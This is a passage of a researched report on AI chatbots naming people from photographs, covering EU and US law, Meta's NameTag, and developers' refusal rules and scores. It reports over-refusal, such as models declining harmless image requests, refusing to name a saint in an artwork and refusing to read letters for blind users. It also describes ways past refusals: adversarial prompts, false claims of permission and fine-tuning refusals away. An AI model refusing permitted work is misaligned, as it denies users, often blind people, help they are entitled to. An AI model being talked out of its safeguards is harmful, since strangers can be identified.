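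If regulators apply this reading to chatbots, the exception will give developers little help even with very famous people. Their best case is probably a politician's official portrait, since she publishes it partly so that voters will know her face, but the developer would still need an ordinary legal basis for processing her data. Explicit consent, another exception, is impractical because users can upload pictures of anyone.

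### Are names in a model's weights personal data?

German and European regulators disagree about whether a model stores personal data. In a 2024 discussion paper, Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that a large language model doesn't, because its weights hold only relationships between fragments of text. The model's inputs and outputs can still be personal data.

The European Data Protection Board took a more cautious view in *Opinion 28/2024*. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data from the model, or of obtaining it intentionally or unintentionally through queries, is insignificant. Regulators have to judge this case by case.

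A model that reliably names Barack Obama from his face would struggle to pass that test. Training it to refuse might not be enough, since new instructions alone got GPT-4.1 and Claude to name people in the test of six models. If the weights contain personal data, people could try to use their rights to erasure and correction against the model itself. The developer would have no separate record to delete, so it might have to filter the answers or train the data out of the model. The duty to keep personal data accurate could also apply when a model gives someone the wrong name. The board's opinion guides regulators but doesn't bind courts, and it is still unsettled whether models that name faces contain personal data.

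### What the AI Act bans

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, bans AI systems that "create or expand facial recognition databases" through untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or security cameras (Article 5(1)(e), quoted in Inside Global Tech's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, 2025). The ban has applied since February 2025.

A developer that gathers hundreds of millions of captioned web pictures is scraping faces without looking for anyone in particular, but it is less clear whether this counts as building a face recognition database. The European Commission's guidelines describe a database as a collection organised for rapid search and retrieval, which doesn't fit model weights well. According to the law firm Freshfields, the guidelines also exclude databases used only to train or test AI models, as long as the people in the pictures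 are not identified.

That condition is a problem for a dataset whose captions identify many of the people. In its summary, *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*, another law firm, CMS, gives an example of banned conduct: collecting millions of social media photos without consent to train facial recognition models. General chatbots aren't built mainly for facial recognition, so the example doesn't settle whether the ban applies to them. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, notes that under the guidelines, posting a picture on social media isn't consent to its inclusion in a facial recognition database.

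The rules on remote biometric identification fit an ordinary chatbot even less well. The Act defines these systems as ones that identify people without their active involvement, typically at a distance, by comparing their biometric data with those in a reference database. A model that answers from its weights has no such database, unless a court treats the weights as one. A chatbot that sent the face to a face search service would be using a reference database. Recital (14) ties the Act's notion of biometric data to the GDPR's, so the earlier doubts about image encoders apply here too.

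Even where the definition fits, the ban covers only real-time identification in public spaces for law enforcement, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. Police can seek authorisation to use such identification for certain serious crimes but not to find a shoplifter, according to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*.

Other remote identification systems count as high-risk under Annex III, a list of sensitive uses. Their developers will have to manage risks, keep logs and provide for human oversight, and in most cases two people will have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. These duties were to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *The National Law Review*, July 2026). For AI built into products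 that other EU safety laws regulate, they start on August 2, 2028. Neither postponement affects the scraping ban.

### Does the AI Act oblige chatbots to refuse?

No article of the EU AI Act forbids a model to answer "Who is this?", and the high-risk duties set conditions for identifying people rather than banning it. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties on documentation, copyright and, for the most capable models, systemic risk. In the July 2025 test of six models, a model from the French company Mistral identified Obama, five months after the scraping ban took effect. This doesn't prove the answer was lawful, but it is evidence against the idea that every developer in Europe has to block such requests.

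The GDPR gives developers a better reason for caution. A company that trains its model to decline to name people in photos can argue that it doesn't process their faces to identify them, even though the model's encoder still turns those faces into numbers. Training a model this way can reduce legal risk, but no EU law explicitly requires it.

### Illinois: photographs and face geometry

In the United States, the most important law on the subject is the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 (BIPA). It protects a "scan of hand or face geometry" but excludes photographs. Companies have often argued that this exclusion also covers anything software extracts from a photograph.

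Courts have generally rejected the argument that Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act doesn't cover facial geometry taken from photographs. In an early case over Facebook's photo tagging, a judge let the users' claim proceed because the software scanned face geometry, as ITPro's *Facebook fails to throw out photo-tagging privacy lawsuit* reported. Inside Privacy's *Court Rejects Dismissal of Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act Against Clearview AI* reports that a court hearing claims against Clearview AI distinguished the photograph, which the law doesn't protect, from the facial geometry in it, which the law does. IBM made the same argument about *Diversity in Faces*, a research dataset of Flickr photos, and lost, according to Biometric Update's *Six of eight claims in IBM biometric data privacy suit upheld*.

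A company that collects face geometry has to publish a retention policy, give written notice of why it is collecting the data and how long it will keep it, and get a written release. People can sue without showing harm beyond the violation itself, and can recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. Since 2024, repeated scans of the same person by the same method have counted as one violation. A successful claim by a million people could cost a company $1 billion even if it was merely negligent.

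BIPA can apply without a gallery of faces, so not having one won't necessarily protect a chatbot's developer. The parties would dispute whether an image encoder scans face geometry. The developer could say that the encoder only turns squares of a picture into numbers, most of which have nothing to do with a face. A plaintiff could point out that Rubab and colleagues converted face recognition embeddings into CLIP's format, which suggests that the two kinds of embedding contain much of the same information.

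The law may also cover only data that can identify the person. Biometric Update's *Biometric data privacy claims proceed against Meta and Google* describes a lawsuit by a man without a Facebook account, whose face the site had scanned in other people's uploads. The trial judge found it absurd to require Meta to get consent from strangers. In 2024 a federal appeals court also ruled for Meta on the consent claim, because the "face signatures" Facebook made of non-users couldn't identify them.

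Applied to chatbots, this reasoning could give a film star more protection than a passer-by because the model can identify only the star, even though the passer-by generally needs protection more. Other rulings leave more room for claims. In a dispute about Messenger's face filters, the judge found it sufficient at an early stage that Meta could plausibly match the scans to users' names, according to Nelson Mullins' *Meta's Bid to Dismiss Biometric Privacy Class Action Rejected*. In June 2026, another judge left open whether Meta had obtained a woman's voice recordings in a way that could identify her, according to Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*.

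Consent is also difficult because a chatbot can ask the person who uploads a picture to agree to its terms, but it has no contact with anyone else in the picture. Even the uploader's agreement may not be enough. MLex's *Meta loses US summary judgment ruling in Messenger and Messenger Kids case* (2026) reports that the judge in the Messenger case wouldn't let a choice of California law in Meta's terms displace BIPA. But Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'* reports that in September a California judge dismissed a different voiceprint suit because the user had accepted Meta's terms.

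A pending suit against Google comes closer to ordinary chatbot use. In late 2025, an Illinois man uploaded a close-up of his own face to Gemini and asked for edits such as a professional portrait. He sent the picture willingly but claims Google broke the law by scanning it, according to Legal Newsline's *Google Gemini face scans violate IL biometrics law*. The radio station Cities 92.9 reports that he wants to represent potentially thousands of other Illinois users. The case is about photo editing, but a ruling on whether Gemini scans face geometry would also matter for naming faces.

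Some BIPA claims may fail if the work was done outside Illinois. Amazon and Microsoft argued that the law doesn't cover such work when they were sued over the same Flickr pictures as IBM, and in 2022 a federal judge in Seattle agreed. No court appears to have decided whether a model that names people from its weights violates BIPA.

### Texas and China

Texas also regulates face geometry, but it has written an exemption for AI training into its law, in force since January 2026.

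| | Illinois | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Written notice and written release | Notice and consent, in no set form |
| Who can sue | The person affected | Only the state's attorney general |
| Maximum per violation | $5,000, or actual damages if higher | $25,000 |
| Training AI models | No specific exemption | Exempt, unless someone uses the system to identify a specific individual |

The Texas exemption comes closer than anything else in these laws to directly addressing models that name faces. A chatbot that declines to name people probably qualifies, but one that names film stars on request may not, because users are asking it to identify a specific individual. A developer could argue that it didn't deploy the system for that purpose. No court appears to have ruled on this. Under the Texas law, a picture's presence on the internet also doesn't count as consent unless the person in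 it made it public.

The two states' laws have changed what companies offer. MLex reports that, according to the plaintiffs in the Messenger case, Meta switched off its face filters in Illinois and Texas in 2022.

China also distinguishes between training and use. Its *Measures for the Security Management of the Application of Facial Recognition Technology*, in force since June 2025, require anyone who processes faces with this technology to have a specific purpose and a sufficient need, but they exempt research and algorithm training. China's general privacy law still applies to that training and treats biometric data as sensitive. The rules don't make clear whether a general chatbot that names a celebrity is using facial recognition technology.

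### NameTag, the feature Meta didn't release

*The New York Times* reported in February 2026 that Meta was planning a face recognition feature for its smart glasses. In June, *WIRED* found code for the feature, which Meta calls NameTag, in the Meta AI app that works with the glasses. Core parts of the code had been in the app since January, according to Android Authority (2026).

The code contained three models. Antipov (2026) explains in *Загрузили фото в соцсеть?* that one found a face in the camera's view, another cropped it, and the third turned it into a numerical template, or faceprint. The app could then compare that faceprint with others on the wearer's phone. NameTag would therefore have been an ordinary face recognition system with a gallery.

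The facial recognition code was inactive. Engadget's *Wired found code for an unreleased facial recognition feature* reports that a security researcher reviewed the code and found that it wasn't sending biometric data to Meta. But more than 50 million people had downloaded the app, and Meta could have sent updates to the collection of faceprints on their phones.

Meta's spokesman Andy Stone called the report "shoddy" and "intellectually dishonest" (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta walks back facial recognition in Meta AI app*). The company maintained that the feature did not exist but removed the code a day after the report (Constantin, 2026, *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app*). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the removal a win for public pressure (Quintin and Alajaji, 2026, *VICTORY*).

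But in July Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told the journalist Nicholas Thompson that the company was still exploring face identification for people with impaired sight. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses* that, according to Bosworth, blind users most often ask to know who is in the room with them. Veterans with brain injuries had asked for something similar, to remind them whom they were talking to. He said they wanted to recognise people they already knew, which wouldn't require a central database of faces.

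### The lawsuit over uploaded photographs

On September 4, 2026, two parents and their children sued Meta in a federal court in Chicago. The plaintiffs are Francisco Alvarez of Illinois and his son, and Jeremy Wahl of California and his daughter, according to The A.V. Club's *More parents sue Meta over how it treats their children*. Their lawyers, Wexler Boley & Elgersma (2026), want the case to cover everyone in the United States whose picture anyone has uploaded to Facebook, Instagram or Meta's generative AI models since September 2021. The families are suing under BIPA and California's rules on privacy and the commercial use of a person's likeness.

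The suit combines two distinct accusations. One is that Meta used Facebook and Instagram pictures to develop NameTag and to make faceprints for it. If the plaintiffs can prove this, existing rulings on face geometry should help them. But, as Antipov notes, the plaintiffs concede in their complaint that Meta hasn't disclosed which photographs it used for faceprints, or whether any came from Facebook or Instagram. They hope to learn this once Meta has to hand over documents.

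The other accusation matters more for vision-language models. The plaintiffs argue that training the image generators Emu and Muse Image on people's photographs created and stored biometric information about them, and that submitting a picture in a prompt can do the same. Antipov reports that Meta first trained Emu on 1.1 billion pairs of images and text. The size of the dataset doesn't show that the model holds a faceprint of anyone in it. If a court accepted the plaintiffs' theory, it could apply to almost any developer that trains on pictures of people, including those whose chatbots refuse to name them.

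Meta called the suit meritless, said it had been open about how it uses people's information to build AI, and pointed out that it had never released NameTag. The company has settled facial recognition cases before, for $650 million in Illinois over photo tagging and for $1.4 billion with Texas in 2024. Both settlements concerned a system that, unlike NameTag, was in use until Facebook shut it down in 2021.

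In November Meta asked an Illinois federal judge to dismiss what appears to be this case. According to Law360's *Meta Looks To Toss Facial Data AI Training Claims*, Meta argued that the plaintiffs can't show it used their specific photos. Hintersdorf and colleagues' identity inference attack shows that such proof is sometimes possible, but the attack wouldn't work unchanged on an image generator, which doesn't match names to pictures.

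Meta also argued that BIPA doesn't apply to it because it has a financial services subsidiary. BIPA exempts financial institutions that are subject to a federal privacy law, as the law firm Dorsey explains, and courts have read the exemption broadly enough to cover DePaul University and the voice technology company Pindrop. But a judge refused to extend it to Amazon merely because Amazon served a financial company, according to Biometric Update's *Pindrop exempted from biometric data privacy lawsuit*. If Meta won on this ground, the court might never decide whether training on a photograph collects face geometry.

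A separate suit accuses Meta of storing private videos from its glasses to train AI, and includes claims on behalf of bystanders (Law360, *Meta AI Glasses Privacy Suit Expands To Add Bystander Class*). As of early December 2026, no ruling had been reported on the motion to dismiss the September suit, and Meta had not announced a release of NameTag.

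## Which models refuse to name people, and how consistently?

Developers have mostly set their own rules on whether their chatbots should name people, and those rules differ. In the July 2025 test of six models, those from Google, Meta, Mistral and Alibaba named Barack Obama from a photograph, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 didn't. The test also showed that both of these models could identify the people they refused to name.

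A company's published rule is only partial evidence of what its model does. Companies often revise their rules and replace their models, so a statement about either needs a date.

### OpenAI's first rule

OpenAI began giving outside testers access to GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts pictures, in March 2023. One early partner was Be My Eyes, which makes tools for blind people and people with low vision. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition*, the model could recognise prominent people such as OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but not people with few pictures online. By then the testers' tool had stopped describing people and begun blurring their faces.

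In July 2023 OpenAI said it wasn't ready to release face recognition to the public. One reason was that some places require consent to use biometric data, according to Biometric Update's *ChatGPT facial recognition potential makes OpenAI nervous*.

OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card*, a safety report that accompanied the model's wider release in September 2023, set out the company's rule on naming people. GPT-4V was to refuse both identification, where a user uploads a picture of a person and asks who it is, and verification, where a user uploads two pictures and asks whether they show the same person. The rule made no exception for celebrities.

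OpenAI tested its model on two public collections of celebrity photographs, a set of pictures of members of Congress, and pictures of employees, who stood in for private and "semi-private" people. The company found it could get the model to refuse more than 98% of requests to identify someone and reduce its accuracy to 0%.

The second figure does not show whether GPT-4V could recognise the faces. OpenAI generally offered five possible answers in its accuracy tests, and a model that guessed among five names would score about 20%. A score of 0% therefore suggests that the model declined to choose. It also suggests that the replies in the remaining 2% of cases contained either a wrong name or no name.

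An outside test found much less consistency. In Liu and colleagues' MMBench, GPT-4V seems to have refused only around a quarter of the celebrity questions. Even if half of those questions were about landmarks and objects, it would have refused only about half of the questions about people. But in Feng and colleagues' small test, GPT-4V named none of the 15 celebrities. The tests used different pictures and prompts, and the wording of the request probably mattered a good deal. A model may refuse "Who is this?" on privacy grounds but answer "Which of these four is it?" because it resembles a quiz question.

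OpenAI described the refusals as "fairly broad but imperfect" and presented the rule as provisional. It asked whether models should identify public figures such as the mathematician Alan Turing, and whether blind users should get special consideration. It was already working on letting Be My Eyes describe faces without naming the people.

### Scores for o3 and o4-mini

In April 2025 OpenAI (2025) published person identification scores for o3 and o4-mini, two models that reason at length before they answer, alongside those for the older o1. OpenAI had trained all three to refuse requests to identify people. The scores appear to be the share of requests that a model correctly refused. Adversarial requests are written to get around the refusal. The last column is calculated from the scores.

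| Model | Ordinary requests | Adversarial requests | Chance that at least one of ten adversarial requests succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 93% |
| o4-mini | 1.00 | 0.88 | 72% |
| o3 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 40% |

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, which is unlikely. A model that resists one trick may resist similar ones, but a user can also learn from each failure, which would make success more likely. Either way, refusing 95% of adversarial requests protects people much better against a casual user than against a persistent one. A success in this test isn't necessarily a correct identification, since the model may have given a wrong name.

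OpenAI trains its o-series models to reason through its written safety rules before they reply. This could help them recognize a disguised request, but it doesn't explain why o3 did so much better than o1, which reasons in the same way. The models can also crop pictures and search the web while they reason. OpenAI didn't specify whether those tools were on for the identification test, which matters because a model with web search can name people from context clues alone.

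These scores also don't measure over-refusal, which means declining requests that the developer's policy would allow. A model that refused every question about any picture with a person in it would score a perfect 1.00. A fuller test would include harmless requests, such as reading a name from a caption or describing what someone is wearing.

OpenAI's broader tests suggest that some of its models often refused harmless requests. The *GPT-4.5 System Card*, from February 2025, reports that GPT-4.5 answered 31% of harmless requests combining pictures and text, GPT-4o 48% and o1 96%. All three avoided unsafe replies at least 96% of the time, so the extra refusals added very little safety in that test. The harmless requests weren't specifically about naming people. OpenAI also chooses such prompts because they are close to sensitive topics, so everyday refusal rates were surely lower.

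### What OpenAI has tested since GPT-5

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (July 2025) describes a new set of image tests introduced with ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. The tests cover hate, extremism, illicit behaviour, attack planning, self-harm and erotic content, but not person identification.

OpenAI has reused these tests for its later models. They appear in the *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) and the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025), where two versions of GPT-5 score at least 0.98 in every category. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) explains that OpenAI dropped illicit behaviour and attack planning from the set in April 2026 because it measured them elsewhere. The vision section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 3, 2026) uses the same tests and reports a general improvement on the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

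None of these image tests produces a figure comparable to o3's 0.95, so the published trend in OpenAI's person identification scores effectively stops at April 2025. A high score for avoiding extremist content doesn't show whether a model will name an actress. The best outside evidence for GPT-5 is indirect, because although it refused nearly half of the tasks in MultiPriv, most of them weren't about celebrities.

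ChatGPT agent had a related rule against researching personal data online if people would have high expectations of privacy about that data. It correctly refused 98.5% of privacy-invasive tasks in OpenAI's tests. The rule is aimed at what a user might do with a name, such as look up an actress's home address, which is far more private than her name.

OpenAI also changed its training with GPT-5 in a way that makes refusals harder to count. It had trained earlier models either to help fully or to refuse outright, but it trained GPT-5 to give "safe completions", which are meant to be as useful as possible without being unsafe. OpenAI's examples came from biology and cybersecurity, but the same approach to a photograph might produce a helpful description of a woman at an awards ceremony that leaves out her name. A grader who counts only replies such as "I can't help with that" would miss this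 refusal, but counting every missing name would also include cases where the model failed to recognise her.

### OpenAI's other documents

In the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) commits itself to protecting people's privacy. The October 2025 version also assigns every instruction a level of authority:

- Nobody can override a root rule.
- Only OpenAI can change a system rule.
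- The companies that build on OpenAI's models can change a developer rule.
- Users can change a user rule by asking explicitly.
- The context of a conversation can be enough to override a guideline.

A photo agency could switch off a rule against naming faces for its own archive if it were a developer rule, but would need OpenAI's agreement if it were a system rule. The commitment to privacy is too general to settle which level should apply, or whether a film star at a premiere should count as a privacy case at all. OpenAI also acknowledges that its released models don't yet fully follow the document.

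OpenAI's usage policies apply to customers rather than models. The October 29, 2025 version prohibits facial recognition databases made without the consent of the people in them, and real-time biometric identification in public spaces for law enforcement. Both bans resemble those in the EU's AI Act. Neither clearly covers a user who asks a model to identify an actor in one photograph.

OpenAI's help pages don't make clear whether it allows its models to name people. As of September 2026, its *ChatGPT Image Inputs FAQ* listed ten limitations, such as trouble with rotated pictures and with counting objects, and naming people wasn't among them. *Images and vision*, its guide for programmers, also left it off its list in June 2026. Both lists are mainly about technical weaknesses, so the omission isn't evidence either way.

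### Anthropic's rule

As of November 2026, *Vision*, Anthropic's guide to using pictures with Claude, states that Claude "cannot be used to name people in images and refuses to do ...", and refers readers to the company's usage policy. The sentence makes no exception for public figures or for users who upload pictures of themselves.

The rule dates back to at least August 2024, when Anthropic published its system prompts, the instructions it places before every conversation in its apps. Under these instructions, Claude had to respond as if it were "completely face blind", without naming anyone in a picture or hinting that it recognised them. It could discuss a person the user named, but not confirm that the picture showed them.

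When a model is instructed to act as though it can't recognise faces, users can't easily tell whether it is refusing or doesn't know who the person is. The November 2026 wording is clearer, since "refuses" describes a choice. "Cannot be used" is harder to defend as a description of every Claude model, given what Claude Sonnet 4 did in July 2025. Anthropic's guide doesn't give a refusal rate, and the tests described so far don't provide one for the Claude models of late 2026. The guide is therefore good evidence of what Anthropic intends, but weaker evidence of how reliably the current models refuse.

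### Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and Alibaba

Google's chatbots used to refuse to identify people in photographs, but newer models name them. When Google let users upload pictures to Bard in July 2023, the chatbot declined to help with any images of people. By July 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash was naming celebrities. In a 2026 study by Bissias and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro offered names even for a partly obscured photograph, though the names were wrong.

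Google's general policy on prohibited uses of generative AI, revised in December 2024, bans tracking people without their consent and using biometrics without legally required consent. Asking who is on a film poster probably breaks neither rule. The policy would apply much more clearly to using Gemini to track an actor's movements.

It is uncertain how consistently Gemini names people. Gemini 3 Pro is one of the commercial models without a score for people in WorldVQA. Zhou and colleagues didn't publish a refusal rate for each model, so Gemini may have refused often, rarely or only for certain kinds of people.

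Meta's policy for its open models is stricter than the models' behaviour. The acceptable use policy for Llama 3.2, released in September 2024, forbids users to infer private or sensitive information about individuals, including their identity, unless they have obtained the legal right to do so. The policy leaves users to decide whether a request is lawful, and Llama 3.2 Vision does not check before answering. It correctly named 85% of the international celebrities in Peinl and Tischler's pictures.

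Mistral and Alibaba have released some models with even fewer conditions, including Mistral Small 3.2 and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. Both come under the Apache 2.0 licence, which doesn't restrict what people use a model for, although the law still applies. Both companies also run chatbots, whose terms can be stricter. Mistral's model may have refused to name the programmer in the July 2025 test because of a rule that protects people who aren't famous, or because it couldn't identify the programmer.

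The January 2025 acceptable use policy of xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, prohibited violating a person's privacy or right of publicity. That wording could cover some uses of a name, but it doesn't mention naming people in photographs. None of the celebrity tests discussed so far includes a score for Grok.

### Where a developer can apply a rule

A developer can try to keep names out of a model by filtering its training data. OpenAI reported filtering out some personal information for GPT-4o and later for GPT-5.5. According to the *GPT-4o System Card*, OpenAI also let people opt their pictures out, computed a fingerprint of each of those pictures, and used it to remove every copy from the training data.

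A fingerprint of this kind finds copies of one picture but not other pictures of the same person, and a celebrity may appear in many thousands that belong to photographers and newspapers. Removing most of them might not be enough, since Hintersdorf and colleagues could detect two in three people from only ten captioned pictures each. A developer could avoid captioned photographs altogether. The video model that Zellers and colleagues built could rarely name celebrities, but few developers would give up data as useful as captioned photographs for this reason alone.

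Refusal training comes later and changes how the model responds to a request. Trainers pair pictures with questions the model should decline, and reward it for declining. OpenAI described this process for a related problem, questions about a stranger's personality. Testers supplied pictures with questions such as "What is this person's personality type?", people reviewed the examples, and the model learned to reply that it couldn't help.

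Training of this kind changes the model's weights, so it applies in every app that uses the model. But if the developer releases the weights, anyone with some skill can train the refusal away. Miao and colleagues needed only about 25 pictures per person to teach an open model new names, and removing refusals isn't obviously harder.

A company can change a system prompt more quickly than a model's training because it only has to edit text, but the prompt works only where the company inserts it. The system prompts that Anthropic published in 2024 applied to its own apps, not to other companies' software built on Claude. In July 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 initially withheld names even when a tester connected to it directly rather than through those apps, so its refusals probably came partly from training.

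Models don't always follow the instruction with the highest authority. In April 2025, OpenAI found that when its message conflicted with one from the company using the model, o3 followed OpenAI's message 86% of the time and o4-mini 68%. Those tests weren't about photographs, but they suggest that a contrary instruction would often override a rule against naming people if the rule existed only as a system prompt.

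A developer can also put filters around the model. Some change the picture before the model receives it, as when the Be My Eyes tool blurred faces in 2023. Blurring protects privacy by hiding a person's identity, but it also hides her expression, which limits ordinary descriptions. OpenAI has used a more selective filter, which as of June 2026 blocked users from submitting CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. For GPT-4V, OpenAI also extracted any text in a picture and checked it for harmful requests.

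Another kind of filter checks the model's reply. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write the name David Mayer, and OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged the name by mistake. The incident involved text, but a filter for photographs could also block names by mistake. If it blocked every reply containing a celebrity's name, it would stop a model from reading the name on a film poster or repeating one that the user had typed. Avoiding this would require knowing where the name came from, which the reply alone may not show.

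### Celebrity recognition for approved customers

Companies can avoid judging each request by restricting who can use a system. They have done this mainly with dedicated celebrity recognition services, which compare faces with a gallery of famous people.

Microsoft put celebrity recognition and several other face services behind an application process in June 2022. New customers had to explain what they wanted the service for, and existing customers had a year to get approval. Google had already limited its own celebrity recognition service in 2019 to approved media and entertainment companies, for use on professional film and video. It also let celebrities ask to be removed from the service's gallery.

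Amazon has been less restrictive. Its Rekognition service has included celebrity recognition since 2017, and ordinary customers can use it without applying for special access. The service returns a name and a confidence score for each celebrity it finds. It lists unrecognised faces separately, so customers can tell whether a face was unknown or its name was withheld, which is often unclear from a chatbot's reply.

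Vetting customers works only if they can't get the same answer elsewhere. A film archive needs approval to use Google's dedicated celebrity-recognition service, but in July 2025 a programmer with ordinary access to Gemini could get it to name all four actors on a film poster without approval.

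## What should a model do when asked to name someone?

Imagine five pictures, each uploaded with the question "Who is this?" They show a head of state at a lectern, an actor in a film still, a woman with 20,000 followers on a video site, a man waiting for a bus, and a saint in an altarpiece. A developer could train its model to refuse every face, to name public figures only, to rely on captions and other context clues, or to name only people who have agreed to it. It could also try to remove the links between names and faces from the model's weights. If each design worked as intended, the results would look like this:

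| Design | Head of state | Actor | Online personality | Man at bus stop | Painted saint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse every face | No name | No name | No name | No name | Depends on whether a painting counts |
| Public figures only | Name | Name | Disputed | No name | Name |
| Context clues only | Name, if a sign or caption gives it | Name, if the film and role are clear | Name, if her channel's name is visible | Usually no name | Name, from the saint's emblems |
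| Consent only | Name, if he has agreed | Name, if he has agreed | Her choice | His choice | Nobody to ask |
| Links removed | No name from the face | No name from the face | No name from the face | Rarely a link to remove | Probably a name |

No design would correctly name the man at the bus stop unless he had agreed to it or something in the picture revealed his name. But some designs make the model much more likely to give him someone else's name by mistake.

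### Refusing every face

A model under a blanket rule against naming people from their faces doesn't have to judge who is famous. If it may name public figures, it must decide whether a woman with 20,000 followers counts as one, with little to go on but her picture. It will also sometimes mistake a stranger for an actor. A blanket rule avoids both problems and makes it clear to people whether a chatbot will name them. Anthropic's rule for Claude is a blanket rule, as was OpenAI's first rule for GPT-4V.

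The obvious objection is that refusing to name a president at a lectern protects nobody. Defenders can reply that refusing also barely inconveniences the user, who can find the name in a newspaper or with a reverse image search. That is fair for a sighted user with a picture from the news, but much less convincing for a blind user or an archivist with 10,000 unlabelled film stills.

A blanket rule also has to define what counts as a face. *OpenAI Content Policy Misapplication Archive*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, describes a Reddit user who uploaded a well-known religious artwork and asked who the figure was. ChatGPT reportedly replied, "I won't identify real people in images, including religious or historical figures." This is a single second-hand report, so it's unclear how often this happens, but it is a clear case of over-refusal because naming a saint exposes no living person.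 Naming a saint also hardly requires face recognition, since painters identified saints by emblems, such as keys for Peter and a wheel for Catherine.

A developer could exempt paintings from a blanket rule, but would then have to decide whether to exempt a painted portrait of a living politician, a waxwork or a computer-generated likeness. It might also want to exempt photographs of dead people such as Alan Turing. These cases come up less often than questions about fame, so a blanket rule greatly reduces disputes without ending them.

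A refusal rule prevents false names only if the model follows it. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 broke the rule when a tester told them they had permission, and a user who gets a refusal can try Gemini instead.

### What blind users have asked for

The best-documented harm from strict rules is to blind people. Be My Eyes tried out Be My AI, its description tool built on GPT-4V, with nearly 200 blind and low-vision testers from March to early August 2023. By September the group had grown to 16,000. According to OpenAI, testers repeatedly asked for descriptions of the faces and visible features of people they met, people in social media posts and themselves. A sighted person gets this information by standing in a public place or looking in a mirror. One tester was especially grateful for descriptions of family members, including some who had died.

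Most of this was a request for descriptions rather than names. In *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023), Be My Eyes told users that it wasn't talking about identification, which it thought raised legal issues that would take longer to resolve. It complained that blurring and missing descriptions made it hard for blind people to check their own appearance or enjoy family photos. OpenAI hoped to someday let blind people identify others as sighted people do.

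The 2023 evidence is therefore stronger against blurring faces than against withholding names. The argument for naming people is equal access. A sighted person can recognise the president on the news without a caption, or a friend across a room, while a blind person can't do so with software that refuses to name anyone. But a sighted person can't name a stranger at a bus stop, so equal access supports naming famous people and the user's own acquaintances, but not strangers.

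Later research is mostly about description too. In *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025), a study of Be My AI users, one participant was pleased to learn from a picture that a friend was East Asian. Three others reported that the tool had got someone's gender wrong. Another suggested it say "a woman with grey hair" rather than "an older woman".

For *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app that ran GPT-4o. The participants used it for two weeks in late 2024 and made 551 diary entries. They wanted a person described in only 0.62% of entries, adjusted for heavy users, and the model declined in most of those cases. The figure may be low because few people want such descriptions, or because some participants, who were all experienced users of similar apps, had learned not to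 ask.

The refusals were also inconsistent. The model repeatedly refused to tell one participant about gender or eye colour, but it told two others about their own appearance. A request with a spelling mistake got past the restriction. Some participants couldn't get the model to read names or addresses in their letters, yet it transcribed another participant's letter about his salary in full. The model declined 59 of the 549 questions that were answerable from the pictures. Of those 59, 28 were requests to read text and 15 were requests to identify people or objects.

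In this study, caution about personal information interfered with reading more often than with recognising people. A rule against naming people from their faces does not justify withholding a name printed on an envelope. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues argue that developers' safety choices can create "artificial barriers" for blind people, whose alternative is often to show a sighted person something private.

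Accessibility is also a reason to worry about mistakes, because a blind user can't check a name against a face and may greet a stranger as a friend if the name is wrong. GPT-4o gave wrong or partly wrong answers to 22% of the answerable questions.

The people being filmed or photographed also have interests. *From White Canes to Edge AI* (2026), a survey of assistive technology, cites an experiment in which sighted passers-by became more reserved once they learned what a blind person's device could infer about them.

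Some disability advocates distrust companies that use accessibility to justify face recognition. Biometric Update's *Meta plans launch of facial recognition to smart glasses* reports that an internal Meta document proposed introducing the feature at a conference for the blind before releasing it to everyone else. Aboulafia (2026), in *For Meta’s Smart Glasses, Access Is An Afterthought*, calls this use of disability rights a Trojan horse. She points out that blind passers-by can't see the small light that shows the glasses are recording and that disabled people are more likely than others to be stalked.

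Meta was reportedly considering one version that would recognise only people the wearer is connected to on its platforms and another that would recognise anyone with a public account. Aboulafia's objection is persuasive against the broader version, which would let a wearer name strangers. It is weaker against a tool that recognises only friends who have agreed, and such a tool would still meet much of the need that blind users have described.

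### Naming public figures only

A rule that allows a model to name only public figures lets it identify people in the pictures where a name reveals least. News reports of a president's speech already name the president, and a film's credits name its actors. Under this rule, a man photographed at a bus stop should remain unnamed, but that depends on the model recognising that he isn't famous.

Suppose a service runs a million photographs through such a model. Public figures appear in 50,000 of them, and the model names 90% of those correctly. The other 950,000 show strangers, and the model gives 1% of them a famous person's name:

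- Right names: 50,000 × 0.90 = 45,000
- Strangers with a famous name: 950,000 × 0.01 = 9,500
- Share of names that are false: 9,500 ÷ 54,500 = about 17%

About one name in six is false, although the model makes a mistake with only one stranger in a hundred. If it misnames 0.1% of strangers instead, it produces 950 false names, and the share falls to about 2%. For a share *p* of photographs showing public figures, a rate *r* of naming them correctly, and a rate *f* of giving strangers a famous name, the general formula is:

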